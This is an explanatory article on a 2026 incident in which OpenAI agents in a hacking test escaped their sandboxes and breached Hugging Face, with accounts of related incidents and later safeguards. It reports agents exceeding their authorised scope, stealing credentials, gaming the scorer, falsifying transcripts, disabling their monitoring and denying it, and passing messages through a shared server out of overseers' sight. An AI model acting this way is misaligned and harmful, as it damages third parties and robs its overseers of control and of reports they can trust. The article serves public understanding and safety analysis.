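The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

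Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw in question did not let anyone reach the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion. An agent that never gives up on an impossible task will probably try something forbidden eventually.

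Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet or to other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal server that downloaded software packages from the internet and stored them. The sandboxes shared this server, which undermined their isolation. Agents could exploit it to fetch other things from the internet. They could also send each other messages in the names of folders they created on it, using only the access OpenAI had given them for installing software.

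### Warnings before the attack

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw both the notes and the internet access.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

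The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had taken it over, so they rebuilt it and closed the route the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight that night, agents reached the internet by another route.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June the staff noticed the problem within a day and understood much of it, so the failure was in deciding what to do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California alleged in a lawsuit filed in November that OpenAI mistook the activity for part of the test. That mistake is understandable, since hacking is expected during a hacking test. NORAD's officers had the opposite problem in November 1979, when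 test data looked like a real attack.

Rebuilding the server erased the messages, but the research model had been learning from training runs in which agents used the board. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common as training went on. Cleaning the server therefore left the cause in place, much as restarting the Altos at Xerox did not help while a worm segment was still running.

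### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. On the evening of 8 July one of them, which had an impossible task, started the main message board. Three hours later, according to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others.

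On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that somebody had left in a public dataset, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return some of their internal files, including more credentials. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon they could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

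The 700 attackers were a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched, but they included more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

At about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed those agents, but could not establish which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

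### How long the operators took

The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time and come mostly from OpenAI's own chronology.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00.06 | Agents reach the internet after the restart |
| 11 July, 04.38 | A Hugging Face server first returns internal data to them |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
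| 19 July, 12.03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17.37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

In the inequality *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, *T* was about 76 hours, the time between the agents' return to the internet and the first loss of data at Hugging Face. OpenAI took about 276 hours just to notice (*n*). This count understates OpenAI's delay because it starts at the restart and leaves out the warnings in May and June.

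The alert of 19 July was about agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took another five and a half hours to understand the alert and begin to stop the test. During those hours the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud store.

Nobody at OpenAI yet connected this with Hugging Face. On 17 July the company had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials found among the agents' files and was told it already had. The public learned who was responsible five days after the first disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

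People had plenty of time to act in seventy-six hours, whereas they had only ten minutes to respond to the Slammer worm. OpenAI lacked the information it needed, as did Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia. The responders were able to stop the test when they tried.

Hugging Face took about two days to detect the intrusion and cut it off. Its monitoring system used language models to separate real threats from routine noise. The attack happened on a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. To reconstruct the attack, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis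 in hours instead of the usual days.

### Damage, repairs and gaps in the evidence

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. The customer content they accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the test, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and data on its site.

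The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to California's lawsuit, this work occupied the company's security team for two weeks. Replacing a credential makes the stolen copy useless, but nobody can make copied code or data private again. The agents put some of the private material in public repositories, at least once in encrypted form, and OpenAI did not report whether anyone else had downloaded it.

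The agents also used other organisations' accounts and machines as staging posts. They broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Stopping every running agent would not have prevented this, because the keys would still have worked for the next one. OpenAI had to remove the keys and rebuild the whole group of machines.

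Some facts about the attack may never be known. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, an agent made the record show one command while it ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but better tampering would have been harder to find. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the company meant different logs.

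The attack's end date is also in dispute. California counts 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July in its lawsuit, but OpenAI and the outside investigators say the attack ended on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint report, the agents worked out a way to calculate the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. Most of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

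The agents broke into Hugging Face to get past a check that OpenAI was not running. They could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined. Ninety-seven agents mentioned the scorer, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these figures in detail. OpenAI's simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for the answers online, fits some of them, but many were already convinced that their task had no answer.

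Self-preservation does not explain much of this behaviour. Several agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, to get information for the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated and then agreed, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Nobody had assigned the agents to help hundreds of others cheat, which counts against the argument in Social Europe that they lacked agency. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training that rewarded agents for working together. If so, it is an example of the unassigned goals that the UN's scientific panel warned about.

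The agents' reasoning shows they had the information they needed to stop. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

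### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, blamed a "rogue agent" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison files the incident under accidental cyberattacks. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In July Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts released in August contradict Fortune's suggestion but are consistent with the employee's view.

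People who dislike the word "rogue" think it draws attention away from OpenAI. The company gave impossible tasks to persistent agents, removed their usual safeguards, let them share a server and restarted the test two days after discovering that they had taken over the server. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new but its methods as familiar. It recommends old remedies, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code.

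These criticisms are mostly right, but they do not show that OpenAI kept control. By the UN panel's definition, it had lost control, because from 8 to 19 July it could not stop an attack it did not know about. Careless testing caused this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of both a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

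OpenAI found that training had rewarded much the same behaviour, so "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that the agents turned against their training. "Accidental" better describes what the company intended, but it leaves out that many agents recognised the attack as forbidden and continued.

Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and the provision used against Morris requires intentional access. Prosecutors would probably have to persuade a court to treat an agent's purpose as its operator's.

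### Other incidents of 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. At Anthropic, misconfigured tests had let Claude models break into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that one of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

Other companies' agents also used improvised message boards. Wijk and colleagues cite a report on this by the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff had seen unsanctioned behaviour in their own hacking tests. Dubach reports that OpenAI said incidents involving the institute were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

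In September OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework. Forlini (2026) covered the first six in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro. In October the company disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

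California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and disclosed only 27 of these cases. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a loss of control. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denied systematic neglect and said that all large developers face the same risks.

### Pauses, monitors and outside assessors

OpenAI has since required stronger sandboxes for risky tests and has been closing indirect routes to the internet. It has also extended the use of automatic monitors that read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody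 responds.

This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when the staff understood much of what was happening and let it continue. It also gives them written guidance on when to shut a system down before they have found the cause, which Knight Capital's staff lacked in 2012.

OpenAI says that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, a response within an hour would have been quick enough. But OpenAI made that assessment already knowing what the attack looked like, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on an unfamiliar one. Monitoring also works only if the agents cannot interfere with it, and the October incidents showed that some of them could. *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) makes the same point about safeguards in general.

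OpenAI also points to the protections in its commercial products. In its early experiments, agents with the usual product instructions and tools attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often as agents without them. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, at most seven would have remained. They would have had no large group to join, but a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

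The pauses lasted several weeks at most. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in August, according to its September statement *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced the same month that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped during training, and five days later the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. According to Infobae, California alleges in its lawsuit that the pause lasted five days and that work had resumed by 1 October.

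Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November there were also reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been delayed, but OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the incidents.

In mid-November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro, this also helped OpenAI meet its commitments under the White House accord. The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, much more than outsiders could see before. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for reasons of security or intellectual property, according to Inc. Russia.

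### What a more capable swarm could do

OpenAI expects hostile groups to build swarms of agents on purpose and considers attacks more sophisticated than this one a credible near-term threat. The July agents had already assembled a small botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. A program they installed on Hugging Face's servers regularly collected new commands and sent back the results.

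That botnet was still far from a swarm that could survive on its own. The hijacked servers ran only simple programs, while the models that wrote the commands ran on OpenAI's computers. When many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, the attack quickly slowed. To keep running without its operators, a swarm would have to copy the model, a very large file, and run it on powerful hardware that it had stolen or rented. OpenAI did not report that the agents had copied any model. However, the agents did gain administrator rights over some of its research machines, which brought them closer to the necessary access than anyone had intended.

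The agents were also poor at organising themselves. One impersonated another by mistake. Another gave its peers 40 seconds to object to a plan and took their silence for consent. Several confidently predicted when their sandboxes would next restart and were wrong. Such errors waste much of the advantage of having many agents. The agents did correct some of them, though. Within hours of the impersonation, agents had begun signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

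Newer models may be more likely to carry out attacks outside their task. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation with the filters off cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but OpenAI had also switched off its filters for the July test, so the figures are relevant to the next test of that kind.
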